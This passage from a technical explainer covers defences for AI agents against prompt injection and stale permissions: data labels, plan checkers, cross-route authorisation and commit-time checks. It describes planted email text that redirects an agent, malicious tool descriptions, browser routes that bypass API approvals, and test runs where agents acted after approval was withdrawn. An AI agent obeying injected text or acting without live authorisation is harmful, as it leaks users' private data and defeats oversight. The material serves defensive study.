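5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Text planted in an email can't add a step to the plan, but it can change a value, and the labels are meant to catch that change.

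#### A labelled example

Alice asks her agent to get the missing invoice for her Lisbon trip. The plan is to find the booking number in her mail and send it to the travel firm's agent. Her company has set these labels:

| Data | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Alice | Alice, finance server, travel firm |
| Booking confirmation | travel firm | Alice, finance server, travel firm |
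| Letter about travel vaccinations | her doctor | Alice |
| Fake newsletter | unknown sender | anyone |

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for combining such labels. If the system computes *z* from *x* and *y*, only parties who may read both may read *z*:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

The system permits a message only if every recipient is in the reader set of its contents.

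If the quarantined model reads only the booking confirmation, the travel firm may read the result, so the system sends the message. But if the plan searches for all mail that mentions Lisbon, the search returns the confirmation, the doctor's letter and the newsletter. The hidden line then causes the quarantined model to return the text of the letter instead of the booking number. Only Alice may read all the inputs, so the system refuses to send the result to the travel firm.

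The system can block the attack without recognising it, but it would also block the correct booking number, because the label depends on what the model read, not on what it returned. *Sightline* (2026) calls such unnecessary labels "label creep" and reduces them by estimating which inputs affected the output. In tests on AgentDojo, its method removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives and kept the labels on almost all attack data, but this doesn't guarantee that every attack would be blocked. A safer fix for Alice is a plan that opens only messages from the travel firm.

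#### Labels for trust

SPA, Girrens and Wang's 2026 successor to CaMeL, grades every value separately for confidentiality and for integrity (how trustworthy the value is). A value made from several inputs is as confidential as the most confidential input and only as trusted as the least trusted one. The company, not the tool's owner, sets each tool's limits on both grades. If the currency converter may receive only public data, SPA rejects a plan that sends it Alice's letters, even if the converter is described as needing them.

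SPA's planner runs once per request, and a checker examines the whole plan before any tool runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a form of Python, which is hard to analyse in advance. SPA uses a small language with six kinds of step, so the checker can trace every dependency. The checker also counts indirect influence. If a plan files a claim only when an email contains the word "approved", the claim takes on the email's low integrity even if none of the email's text appears in the claim.

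The labels also persist between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, on Monday an agent saves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The account number is still labelled untrusted, so the checker can reject the payment.

An optional mode protects the planner from malicious tool descriptions. A model lists the tools that the task needs, using only the user's request. The planner works from that list, and a later stage matches the listed tools to installed ones. The mode's main limit is that matching can fail, and a malicious tool with a convincing description might still be chosen.

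Labels don't express the order of events, such as approval before payment. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds rules of this kind to CaMeL. Alice's company could require

AG(file_large_claim ⇒ approval_given)

where AG means "at every point on every path through the plan". A program called a model checker examines the plan's possible paths before the agent starts, and returns an example if one breaks the rule. In a test based on a company's security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this, since they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express.

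#### Security results and lost tasks

With flow control on, SPA reduced attack success to 0.0% on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. The agent also completed far fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, it finished 53.0% of them without flow control and 29.0% with it. On the linked version, the figures were 62.5% without and 35.3% with.

Most of the loss came from the integrity rule, because ordinary work depends on outside data. The amount in an expense claim comes from a hotel's email, which is untrusted, so a strict rule would block Alice's honest claims along with false ones. Her company would need to check the amount against a trusted record, such as a card statement, or ask her to confirm it.

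Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of task completion on AgentDojo at up to 30% for CaMeL and a similar system called FIDES. When Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, it completed 49. In 22 of the failures, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and most of the other 26 were refusals by CaMeL's policies. A better planning model could therefore recover some of the lost tasks, but not all.

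*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests even with its data-flow policies switched off. Separating the two models was enough to stop them, so these attacks do not test how well the labels work. A harder test would use attacks that change a value inside a correct plan, such as the bank account in Monday's invoice.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the drawbacks of flow control, because an agent without it would normally have to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore count the tasks each agent completes without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figure was 24.3% for an agent without flow control and 50.1% for FIDES. Their own system, Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, reached 59.1%. This is a good argument for flow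 control in a company that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action.

### The same action by another route

A rule also has to cover every way of performing the action it restricts. Alice's company requires her approval when the agent files a claim over €500 through the finance tool server. But if the agent can operate a browser under Alice's login, it might file a €900 claim through the finance site's web form without asking her. South warns that agents working through the screen bypass authorisation controls built for APIs.

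In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that the company list every route to each consequential action, including screens, command lines, APIs, scripts and MCP tools. All routes must pass through a common enforcement point. Software for each route translates the request into a standard record with ten fields, such as who is acting, the action and the amount involved. The policy applies to this record, so the €900 claim gets the same decision whether it is submitted through the web form or the tool server.

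Each action then takes two steps. In the "prepare" step, the system checks the record and issues a ticket tied to the route, the exact action and the current state of the data. In the "commit" step, it translates the request again, repeats the checks and performs the action once. If the agent prepares a claim through the web form and tries to use the ticket at the API, the system cancels the ticket, because the two routes might fill in different defaults, such as the currency.

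The design also requires separate permission when an agent reads a confidential document by one route and discloses its contents to an outsider by another. This simple data-flow rule tracks only data passed through labelled references, so it could miss a screenshot or text copied to the clipboard.

Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scripted scenarios covering 12 kinds of action and five routes for each:

| Controls | Scenarios decided correctly |
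|---|---|
| a check on the screen route only | 576 (33.3%) |
| one policy shared by all routes | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| the full design | 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy failed on 96 switches between routes, 96 changes of state before the action, and 100 combinations of reading and sending. Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the full design's perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its specification. They didn't test the design inside a real agent product, and they have kept the code private.

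The guarantee also covers only the routes on the list, so a forgotten administration page would remain open. Alice's company could more simply put the €500 check inside the finance server, where it would apply to requests from both the web form and the tool.

### Permission that lapses before the action

Even with one well-guarded route, permission can change between the check and the action. Suppose Alice approves a €900 claim at 10:00, and her agent reads the approval. At 10:01 she remembers that the hotel has already refunded her and withdraws her approval. The agent submits the claim at 10:02, and a finance server that relies on the earlier check will pay it.

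*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and someone rewrote it before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across agent products.

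Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which requires the service to have a complete justification for the exact action at the moment it becomes permanent. The action must match what the person approved, the approval must still be in force, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any required earlier steps must be finished, and the task must not have been cancelled.

When a server checks for approval, a single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose Alice approves payment of a claim, and then someone replaces the attached receipt. Her manager approves payment with the new receipt but later withdraws that approval. If the server checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current receipt, both checks pass, even though Alice's approval relied on the old receipt and her manager's is no longer live.

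In Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, a monitor looks for one complete justification, and the service checks it again in the same indivisible operation that makes the change. If a separate service handles approvals, that service issues a single-use reservation with a time limit. The reservation can remain valid until then even if the approval is withdrawn, so the time limit should be short. CommitGate added less than 1 ms on average to an operation of about 50 ms.

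He also tested how agents respond when permission changes during a task. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent without CommitGate completed the task through an unauthorised action:

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
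| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some requests. The first column is a harsh measure of the models, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's tools could not have revealed the change. A notice helped far more than a status tool, which most models seldom used after the change. But in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the final action before the notice could reach it.

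With CommitGate in place, no unauthorised action went through. The design guaranteed this, because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models responded well to refusals. When the release service refused to publish to a production site, they published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

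### Confirmation, logging and revocation

People can also catch misuse by approving actions, reading logs or withdrawing access. These defences take effect at different times in Alice's two cases, the €450 claim for a hotel stay that never happened and the doctor's letter sent to the travel firm:

| Defence | False €450 claim | Doctor's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | no prompt, because the claim is under €500 | before sending, if messages need approval |
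| Logging | when someone compares the claim with the hotel's records | when someone reads the sent messages |
| Revocation | stops later claims | stops later messages |

#### Confirmation

Confirmation is the only one of these defences that can prevent the first harmful action. The company could lower the €500 threshold to catch the false claim, but Alice would then get more prompts and probably read them less carefully. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will approve by reflex. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite studies from 2011 and 2016, long before current agents. Their own tests assume a reviewer who approves every legitimate action and stops every attack, so they don't measure how often real users approve without reading.

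Reading the approval prompt carefully isn't always enough either, because in two of Santos-Grueiro's advisories the prompt left out some of the arguments that the command ran with. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where the data came from and whether it is trusted. A prompt that read "text from your doctor's letter, to the travel firm" would give Alice a much better chance of catching the leak.

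Flow control also reduces the number of approval prompts. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole email as trusted, so that one endorsement replaces ten approvals if the email contains ten tasks. But if the user endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction, they remove the restriction that would have stopped the agent from following it.

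#### Logging

Reviewers can use a log to catch misuse only after it has happened, and only if they can tell that an entry is wrong. A false claim would appear in the log as a permitted call with a valid token. Santos-Grueiro found a similar problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Its scorer gave full credit for changes made after the customer had withdrawn permission, because it checked only the final contents of the database.

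A useful log therefore records which approval was in force and where the data came from. With CaMeL's labels, an investigator could trace the €450 to the fake newsletter. The log should also distinguish a refused action from one whose outcome is unknown. In Zhu and Wang's design, the system reports "indeterminate" if an action may have gone through but no valid receipt came back. An agent that assumed the claim had failed might file it again, and the company could pay twice.

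#### Revocation

Revocation depends on someone noticing the problem, so it usually comes last. It can stop the agent from filing more false claims if the finance server checks for withdrawn permission when it processes each one. The company should also notify the agent, since most of the models Santos-Grueiro tested stopped when they received a notice in time. Alice's company may be able to recover the €450, but it can't make the clerk forget the doctor's letter, so for private data the check before sending matters most.
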